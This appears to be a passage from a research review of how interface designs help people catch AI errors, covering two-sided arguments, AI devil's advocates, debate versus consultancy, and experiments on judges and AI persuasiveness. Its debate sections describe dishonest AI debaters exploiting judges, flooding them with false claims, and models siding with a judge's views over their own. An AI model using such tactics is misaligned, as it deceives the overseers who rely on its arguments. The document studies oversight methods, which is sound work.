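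One simple safeguard is for the interface to show the sentences around each quotation, since people read what is one click away much more often than what is behind an outside link. Another is to name the sources. Warren and colleagues left the names out, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, although statistics don't prove that a source is reliable. DeepMind's display gave the web address of each quotation and listed every search, but raw search results did not help raters in the second wave, so few may use such a list to find what the AI left out. Having raters look for more evidence online is not a reliable remedy either, because online research can make people more confident in wrong answers.

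A developer can test directly whether the selection of evidence steers reviewers. Half of the raters would see quotations from an AI output that concluded a sentence was "accurate", and the other half would see quotations from one that concluded it was "inaccurate", with both conclusions hidden. If the two groups judged the same sentence differently, the AI's choice of quotations would be influencing them even without a verdict. Jain and colleagues had the material for this test, because for every sentence below DeepMind's threshold, at least 38% of the AI's valid outputs reached the opposite verdict from the majority. However, they showed the opposing outputs only side by side.

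## Arguments for and against each option

Quotations can steer a reviewer if they all support the same hidden conclusion. One remedy is to have the AI present the case for and against every plausible answer and leave the choice to the reviewer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this evaluative AI.

Miller uses two imaginary friends to illustrate two kinds of decision support. Bluster always tells you the best decision, even when unsure, and then explains why it is right. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision-support software works like Bluster. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather consult, and only three chose Bluster.

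### A diagnosis screen

Miller's sample screen helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. It lists seven possible diagnoses and highlights three as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). Miller suggests that such a system could withhold the probabilities, so that no single diagnosis stands out.

The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma. The screen shows that the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then see the evidence for and against melanoma. The software never recommends a diagnosis, so she has to weigh the evidence herself.

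With the single-recommendation design, the doctor would see why the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma and perhaps why it is not a melanoma. She would not see the evidence against the recommended diagnosis, which she would need to catch a mistake.

The doctor also decides which diagnosis to examine first. Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on one explanation did poorly, and those who stayed open to every explanation did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an explanation and then looked for evidence against it. A screen that lets the doctor start from her own suspicion supports this approach.

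Miller recommends the design for infrequent decisions with moderate or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Using it takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The show of hands for Prudence is weak evidence that people would accept the extra work. In experiments that Miller cites, participants liked least the designs that made them think harder, even though those designs reduced over-reliance.

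### Calculating the evidence for a diagnosis

A system can produce the two lists by calculating the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly one sign counts for or against a diagnosis:

weight of evidence = ln(share of cases with the diagnosis that show the sign / share of other cases that show it)

Suppose 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. Bleeding then has a weight of ln(3) = 1.10 in favour of the diagnosis. If 20% of basal cell carcinomas itch, compared with 40% of other lesions, itching has a weight of ln(0.5) = −0.69. If the two signs are unrelated apart from the diagnosis, their weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds of basal cell carcinoma by 1.5.

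The weights still partly reveal the AI's verdict, because a doctor who adds them up for each diagnosis and allows for how common that diagnosis is will arrive at the AI's own ranking. If the AI has misread the photograph, the weights will also be wrong.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a publicly available tool that uses this method to show evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin lesions. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the method in experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this method than when they saw a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation.

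### Considering the opposite

Two-sided arguments may reduce confirmation bias, because people are less prone to it when they explicitly consider how they might be wrong. Recchia and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Lord and colleagues for this effect. A reviewer who has read only the case for "accurate" has to think of the objections herself, and many people will not, so two-sided arguments supply them.

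The design can fail if it creates a false balance. Miller's system gives evidence for and against each option, however likely that option is. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of two-option cases and a reviewer working alone is right on 60%. If the AI argues equally well for both answers, its arguments won't help her identify the right one, and she will still be right about 60% of the time. She may do worse if she abandons a sound first impression because of a clever argument for the wrong answer.

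The design can also fail in the opposite way if the AI argues better for the answer it would have recommended. A reviewer who always chooses the better-argued option would be right 90% of the time but catch none of the AI's errors. She would also feel that she had weighed both sides, so she might trust the result more than an open recommendation.

Two-sided arguments can improve error detection only if the right answer is easier to argue for than a wrong one, even when the AI would choose the wrong one, and the reviewer can recognise the better argument. Live exchanges between two AI systems depend on the same assumptions.

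### Reporting illegal posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on the design. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Users therefore have to match a post to a law, which few are trained to do. The experiment was modeled on Facebook's form for Germany, which lists more than 20 legal provisions.

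The 450 participants lived in Germany, and each saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. They had to choose the provision that an illegal post violated, explain their reasons and recommend an action such as removal. A third of the participants worked without AI, and another third saw one provision highlighted with a short rationale. The rest could read arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted.

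For each participant with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. One post called refugees "an infestation" and demanded their removal, which violates the German law against incitement to hatred. The planned errors for such posts were of three kinds:

- a near miss, such as public incitement to crime
- an overbroad category, such as defamation of religions
- an irrelevant law, such as the one against forging data

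Both displays favoured the same wrong provision, one by highlighting it and the other by giving stronger arguments for it than for the alternatives. The experiment therefore tested what happens when the arguments are strongest for the option the AI favours.

| | Single recommendation | Two-sided arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
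| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Severe action after an overbroad error | 81.5% | 91.7% |

The 28-point difference on error trials is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. When the AI was right, the 4.7-point difference in the other direction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), but the experiment was too small to show that the two displays were equally good on those trials. The evidence that two-sided arguments slowed people down is borderline, with p-values of 0.064 and 0.0498 from two tests.

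People given two-sided arguments were probably better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones than people given a recommendation, not just more sceptical. If every wrong choice made when the AI was wrong counts as accepting its suggestion, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.56 with two-sided arguments and 1.01 with a recommendation, and the bias towards accepting suggestions (c) was 0.14 and 0.61 respectively. These figures are rough because people could reject the AI's provision and still choose another wrong one.

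Two-sided arguments helped most when the error was plausible and therefore hard to spot. Sekwenz and colleagues report that these arguments multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11, but that figure applies only to near misses. Their other estimates imply a factor of about 4 for overbroad categories and no benefit for irrelevant laws. Most people can see that a law on forged data has nothing to do with a hateful post, even when the interface highlights that law.

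The AI support did not improve the written reasons. Two trained raters scored the reasons on four scales, including coverage of the legal elements and depth of reasoning, and found no reliable difference between any of the three groups. According to the paper's abstract, a single recommendation can make the reasons worse, but these results do not support that. The form already asked everyone to mark the legal elements and supporting text, which may have left less for the AI to improve.

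Two-sided arguments also did not reduce what the researchers call over-removal, which is severe action, such as deleting the post or suspending the account, after an overbroad error. The small increase in the table could be due to chance. These actions also may not have been excessive, because all of the posts involved were illegal.

### When a single recommendation would win

The break-even rule shows how accurate the AI would need to be for the single recommendation to give the higher average. It gains 4.7 points when the AI is right and loses 28 when the AI is wrong, so the AI has to be right in more than

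28 / (28 + 4.7) = 86%

of cases. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the single recommendation would average about 84.7% and two-sided arguments 81.6%. A platform that wants as many correctly labelled reports as possible might then prefer the recommendation. A developer looking for the AI's mistakes would not, because reviewers would find the right answer on only 46 of every 100 errors, compared with 74.

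The break-even accuracy of 86% is uncertain because it depends on the estimated difference of 4.7 points, which is itself uncertain. The data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 13 points, which would lower the break-even accuracy to about 68%. They are also compatible with no difference, in which case two-sided arguments would be better at any level of accuracy.

### Placeholder arguments and the unaided group

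Many of the rival provisions had only weak, minimal or placeholder arguments. The few with proper arguments may have stood out from the long list, so that the screen worked partly like a prediction set. That would help people whenever the right provision was among those few. A real AI that fails to identify the right provision may not write a good argument for it, and reviewers would then be less likely to find it.

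The gain might also have come from removing the highlighted answer more than from adding the arguments. The unaided group could help settle this, because it chose from the same provisions with no highlight and no arguments. But Sekwenz and colleagues compared this group with the others only on the written reasons. If unaided people also chose the right provision about 74% of the time, the arguments added nothing on error trials. Without that figure, the experiment shows that two-sided arguments do less harm than a recommendation when the AI is wrong, but not that they improve on having no AI.

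Another feature of the design probably made the errors easier to catch. Each person's two illegal posts were variants of the same offence, and the researchers varied which one came with the error. About half of the participants would therefore have seen the AI judge a similar post correctly before the error trial. People might catch fewer errors in ordinary use, but this feature applied to both displays, so it does not explain the difference between them.

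### Arguments before a conversation with the AI

In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues tested whether arguments for both answers would help people who could also talk to the AI. They recruited 192 online participants and gave each four difficult questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When asked directly, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

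Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. Half then read the model's argument for each answer. Everyone could then question the model for as long as they liked, but could not search the web, before giving a final estimate. They could ask for the model's verdict at any time, so this treatment was milder than hiding the verdict altogether.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
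| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. However, people who had read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. They saw no matching loss of accuracy on the questions that the model got right.

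People who had read both arguments were also less swayed by the model. The odds they gave its answer typically rose about threefold over the conversation, compared with fivefold for the others. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would make people more selective, widening the gap between how far they moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. They found no evidence of this, so the arguments may mainly have made people more cautious.

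Participants were still poor at detecting errors. Across both groups, 72 of the 192 error trials (37.5%) ended with the right answer, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of all error trials, participants had noticed a contradiction or pieced together the answer from the model's replies to different questions. A more capable model that stayed consistent while defending a wrong answer would give them fewer such clues.

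Some participants could earn a £6 bonus if imitating their questions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by ten percentage points. Offering the bonus made no significant difference, and nobody's questions achieved that increase.

### Research that starts from the AI's answer

The second study replaced the conversation with web research. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a stronger model that was also right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For a question about translating the English word "cry" into Lojban, the list included looking up the exact meanings of two Lojban words. This study did not test two-sided arguments.

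Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many of the claims in a wrong answer can be true, and the researchers suspect that people took each confirmed claim as support for the conclusion. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for every right answer, but this did not prevent the rise in confidence.

The list of points to check did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Among the first 67 participants, it made performance slightly but significantly worse. People with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer when that answer was right but just as far when it was wrong, which is the opposite of what a reviewer needs. Expert reviewers judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

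Ten more people answered the questions with web research but no AI, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 6 and 4 in the two assisted groups. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Following the AI would produce the narrower spread in the assisted groups, because it pulls both strong and weak participants towards the AI's own score of 75%. But the group without AI was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

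These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants may have outperformed a chatbot by answering what they knew and deferring to it on the rest. Recchia and colleagues base this explanation on conversation length. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (3.6 and 5.8 in a replication). If careful questioning had exposed the chatbot's mistakes, longer conversations might have produced more right answers.

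Another explanation is that harder questions led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Conversation length made no difference to accuracy in the same experiment's reading-comprehension task, so the reanalysis does not explain why people and the chatbot did well together on that task.

### Contrasting explanations in fact-checking

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) included an early test of two-sided arguments in fact-checking. When the language model was wrong, people relied on it less if it had explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false than if it had given an ordinary explanation. But people given two-sided explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who used a search engine. Combining the model's explanations with search results was also no better than search results alone.

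Similarly, in DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters who saw two AI outputs with opposite verdicts did not differ clearly from unaided raters, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Two-sided arguments look much better in some experiments than in others, partly because researchers compared them with different alternatives. They reduce the harm from a persuasive wrong answer, but there is little evidence that reviewers who read them catch more errors than those who work without AI or search for themselves.

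### An AI devil's advocate

An AI can argue against the leading option instead of arguing for every option. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an experiment on group decisions by Chiang and colleagues (2024), in which a language model played devil's advocate against either an AI's recommendation or the majority opinion.

Whether an advocate challenges the AI or the majority matters when the two disagree. If the AI is wrong and most of the group has noticed, challenging the AI supports the majority's correct judgment, while challenging the majority pushes people back towards the AI's error. If the group has already accepted a wrong recommendation, both kinds of advocate argue against the same mistake.

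*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example prompt for such a system. When a group is choosing between applicants, the model must identify the current favourite and give strong reasons for a rival in no more than 75 words. It must stick to factual differences, invent nothing and avoid saying which qualities matter most. These rules limit the model's influence, but it must still argue for a rival when the favourite really is the best applicant. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence that the group is wrong, and people have to judge the objection on its content.

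An objection can also make it easier for people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members discussed decisions with an AI devil's advocate present. One said afterwards that it made them feel less alone: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought the extra effort pointless if the outcome stayed the same. The paper suggests that moderate criticism could improve decisions, while too much could overload the group and make people less willing to use the system. A reviewer who gets an objection on every case, including the many on which the AI is right, could easily start to ignore the objections altogether.

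## Debates between AI systems before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge decides which is right. When an AI instead writes a separate case for each option, neither case has to include a rebuttal of the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

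### How a debate works

A theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), describes a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Experiments with human judges typically follow these steps:

1. The researchers choose a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters are often two copies of the same model.
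2. Both debaters present an opening argument, usually within a word limit.
3. In later rounds, they attack each other's arguments and defend their own. Some protocols also let the judge ask questions.
4. The judge chooses an answer and rates her confidence in it.

In a simultaneous debate, each debater sees only the earlier rounds before writing. In a sequential debate, the debaters take turns, so the second debater has already read the opponent's argument for that round. If the question is about a document the judge cannot see, the debaters may support their claims with verified quotations from it. The judge then knows that the quoted words are in the document, but not whether they represent it fairly.

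In an example from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two debaters disagree about American aviation policy in the 1970s. One argues that the United States restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and points to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other argues that the government had only funded exploratory research, and says, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

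### Why a reply might expose a lie

Debate rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. For example, the windmill quotation from the experiment by Warren and colleagues misled because half of it was missing. In a debate, the opponent would have a reason to find the missing half, whereas an AI that lists arguments for each side has no such reason to check whether its own quotations mislead.

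Replies can also narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, which the judge has no time to add up. She asks each debater for the subtotals of the two halves. Because their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and she asks them to split that half again. After ten splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which she can read. With a written argument for each total and no replies, she would still have 1,024 invoices to check.

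This works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step and the judge can check it. In an "obfuscated argument", neither debater can locate the flaw, so the honest one has nothing specific to show the judge. Judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal work on debate treats the verifier as an algorithm that needs only a few human judgments. The paper's own guarantees, which apply to a person questioning a single model, depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

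The human experiments described here used a few rounds of ordinary prose, so they test whether people can recognise the better argument, but not whether they can settle a long dispute by breaking it into parts. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, one-turn debates, in which the two sides could not reply to each other, neither helped nor misled raters.

### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge questions it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in an early human study by Michael and colleagues arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

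The even split makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right 50% of the time, however much the AI knows. If the same judge always agreed with a real system that was right on 75% of questions, the judge would be too. So even if debate beats assigned consultancy, it may not beat asking the AI.

A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it considers right. Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, also proposed training the AI to make its chosen answer convincing, which would make open consultancy harder for debate to beat. Recchia and colleagues used a version without this training and note that even this is difficult to beat reliably.

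Letting the AI choose its side creates another problem, because it may choose the side the judge already favours. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave models a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the models' own and asked which position they wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's position over their own. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so models might behave differently on factual ones.

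Another comparison, double consultancy, presents an AI argument for each answer but allows no rebuttal. It is the best test of whether rebuttal adds anything. Recchia and colleagues report that it was the strongest of the comparisons Arnesen and colleagues tried in 2024.

### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first human experiments were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long passages and found that short debates did not help people answer more accurately, whether the debaters had one turn or two.

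In later experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges in this setting were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges in that study reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

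Hiding the text from the judge makes the experiment easy to control, but it also makes debate look more useful than it might be elsewhere. Any accurate quotation gives the judge new information, and verification stops the debaters from inventing evidence. More quotations may not help a judge who can already see all the evidence but has trouble understanding it. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that, with AI judges and no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly.

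### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on questions where people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones. Knowing the scientific consensus did not guarantee the right answer, and both groups were right a little over 60% of the time before they heard from the AI.

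In each session, the judge gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. The judge could question the AI systems, which had relevant sources to cite.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
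| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy. About half of the 15.2 points comes from the fall in mainstream judges' accuracy after consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

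The published counts also allow a calculation of how judges did when the consultant was right and when it was wrong.

| Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

This is severe over-reliance, since judges lost more than 23 points when the consultant was wrong. The comparison also depends heavily on the even split. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more often, their average accuracy would match the 70.1% from debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. A developer whose AI is right on 90% of cases would get a higher average from open consultancy than from debate, but judges would still miss most of the AI's errors.

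Debate also led to better-calibrated confidence than consultancy did, though calibration was still not good. The judges' Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

### Judges who start with false beliefs

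Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about scientific and technical subjects such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses at random where necessary.

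In the main comparison, participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. One group read a three-round debate, with up to 100 words per turn, and another questioned a consultant. Both groups then answered the question again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and nobody had access to a hidden text.

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
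| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no gain. But starting accuracy was low because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, average accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, and with only 92 people, the difference is not statistically significant.

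The changes in individual answers are stronger evidence for debate than the final score. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Tossing a coin would have changed about half of the answers in both groups. After consultancy, 16 of 39 people corrected a wrong answer and 18 of 41 gave up a right one, so people switched at almost the same rate whether their first answer was right or wrong. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

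The comparison between the groups is less certain. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

The task may also have made lies easier to expose. The debater with the false statement also had to argue in line with the general false belief. In the aviation example, it had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, although its opponent could name Concorde. A dishonest AI free to choose its lie would probably pick a less sweeping one. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

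The paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions has little support. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same subject. They answered 50.6% of the original questions correctly before the debate and 58.4% of the new ones afterwards. The 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons). Because nobody answered the new question before the debate, the experiment also cannot show how much any individual learned.

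A person who asked an AI directly would probably have done much better. When the researchers gave these questions to five leading models without assigning them any beliefs, the models were right about 85% to 93% of the time before any debate. Debate can still have a point, because its purpose is to supervise an AI that might lie, but a developer whose AI is usually honest would lose a lot of average accuracy by relying on judges like these.

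### Votes among several judges

If one judge is only slightly better than chance, several might do better together. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is then right with probability

3a² − 2a³

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single judge.

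For their analysis, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in different experiments and had never voted together. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups after the debate.

With weighted voting, groups reached 86.1% accuracy when most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44.4% when most had started with a false one. Voting can thus preserve a misconception that most judges share. Voudouris and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, suggest choosing a diverse jury so that a dishonest debater cannot win by exploiting the same weakness in every judge. This would require jurors who make different mistakes on the question.

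Confidence also helped show which judgments to trust. In a pooled sample of judges who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall. Among the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75.0% were right. A developer could accept those judgments and send the other cases to experts, though a quarter of those accepted would still be wrong.

### Persuasive AI

Debate fails if judges choose the more persuasive side rather than the correct one, and current AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI systems with people who argue professionally or competitively. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI.

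Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views by 8.3 points on average relative to a neutral conversation. The AI systems moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place did not significantly improve their results. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

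The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it averaged about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

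These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They give a strong reason not to let a reviewer discuss a case with a single AI that is trying to persuade them. In a debate between copies of the same model, both sides have the same general skill, so what matters is whether arguing for the truth gives one side an advantage.

Khan and colleagues' evidence is encouraging on this point, although it comes from AI judges and debates about a text the judges could not see. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and use the one most likely to win. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Consultants already argued well for right answers, so the extra persuasiveness helped the wrong ones more. In a debate, the AI arguing for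 the wrong answer also faced a more persuasive opponent.

A dishonest debater can have an advantage over an equally skilled honest one, because a false claim can be quicker to make than to refute. If a false claim takes ten words and a good rebuttal takes 30, a dishonest debater can make ten false claims in a 100-word turn, and its opponent can rebut only three of them in the same space. Word limits reduce the number of claims but don't correct this imbalance. A better rule might require the debaters to settle one disputed claim before moving to the next, or let the judge treat a proven falsehood as a reason to doubt everything else that debater has said.

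Training could make the problem worse by rewarding debaters for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. But they also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained through debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained with ordinary AI feedback. Neither result shows how well a human judge would do against debaters trained to persuade her.

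### Speaking order and the debaters' own beliefs

The order of speaking can affect the judge's decision. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, four models debated 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. That debater could respond to the latest argument, and its opponent could not answer its final one. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage. The judge still sees one argument above the other, so researchers also prepare a version of each debate with the order reversed.

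A deeper objection is that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. In the same experiments, models won more often when they defended their own beliefs, which the researchers treated as the positions a model kept choosing when they reworded the question. But another AI rated the models' arguments against their own beliefs as higher in quality, particularly for clarity and relevance, so a judge who rewards polish might favour the wrong side.

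If the AI knows the truth, this tendency helps the judge, because the debater assigned the lie will argue less persuasively. If the AI is sincerely mistaken, the same tendency works against her, because the debater with the right answer has to defend something it believes to be false while its opponent argues sincerely for the error. A judge who reliably picks the more convincing side would reproduce the AI's verdict. Carro and colleagues describe a related result from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026): without a hidden text, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

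To measure error detection, researchers would need to ask the AI for its own answer before each debate. They could then compare judges who read the debate with unaided judges on the questions that the AI got wrong. Carro and colleagues did not report how often their debater model could give the right answer, but a leading model would almost certainly say correctly that Concorde flew and that astronomers have confirmed planets outside the solar system. Their results therefore mostly concern whether people can detect a lie when another AI has the right answer and argues for it. They provide little evidence about whether debate helps people catch an AI's honest mistakes.

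## Judging before seeing the AI, alone and in panels

Hedges, lists, quotations and debates all change what the AI shows the reviewer. A timing rule can leave the AI's output exactly as it is and change only when she sees it. For a radiologist who grades a mammogram with a program's help, there are four main options:

1. She reads the program's grade and then examines the scan.
2. The grade and the scan appear together.
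3. She records her own grade, sees the program's, and can then revise hers.
4. The scan appears alone, with a button that reveals the program's grade.

The first two differ little in practice, because a grade takes a second to read and a scan takes much longer. The fourth lets the radiologist choose the order, and if she always presses the button straight away, it works like the first. Only the third guarantees that she commits to her own judgment before she sees the program's.

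### What a recorded first judgment adds

A first judgment is useful even if the reviewer later changes it. Measuring over-reliance normally requires a separate group that works without AI. When reviewers answer first, each case has its own unaided baseline, so a developer can track error detection during ordinary work. The developer can also see when reviewers change their minds, and whether they mostly abandon wrong answers or right ones. Having the first judgment also makes it possible to alert reviewers only when the software's result differs from theirs. In Germany's PRAIM study, for example, an alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan normal that the software had classified as suspicious.

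A reviewer who knows that the AI's answer is coming may enter a quick guess as her baseline, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. She may also have asked another AI already. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learning conference ICML used watermarked papers to detect forbidden AI use in 2026. The conference flagged about 1% of all reviews, all from reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use language models.

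Reviewers who judge a case first can still defer to the AI when they see its answer. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people abandoned more than a quarter of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) recorded such changes in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging graded mammograms of 223 breasts on the BI-RADS scale and rated their confidence. Four weeks later, they saw the same mammograms again, with their earlier answers and the output of commercial AI software. They could revise their grade, their confidence rating or both, but had to give a reason for any change.

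The residents changed 216 of their 2,230 grades. Compared with grades agreed by two experts, 131 of the changes were improvements, 80 made the grade worse and five did neither. Because the good and bad changes largely offset each other, exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be chance. The gain was larger on the grades that can lead to a biopsy. The residents now recognised 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for these grades, up from 72.0%, without more false alarms.

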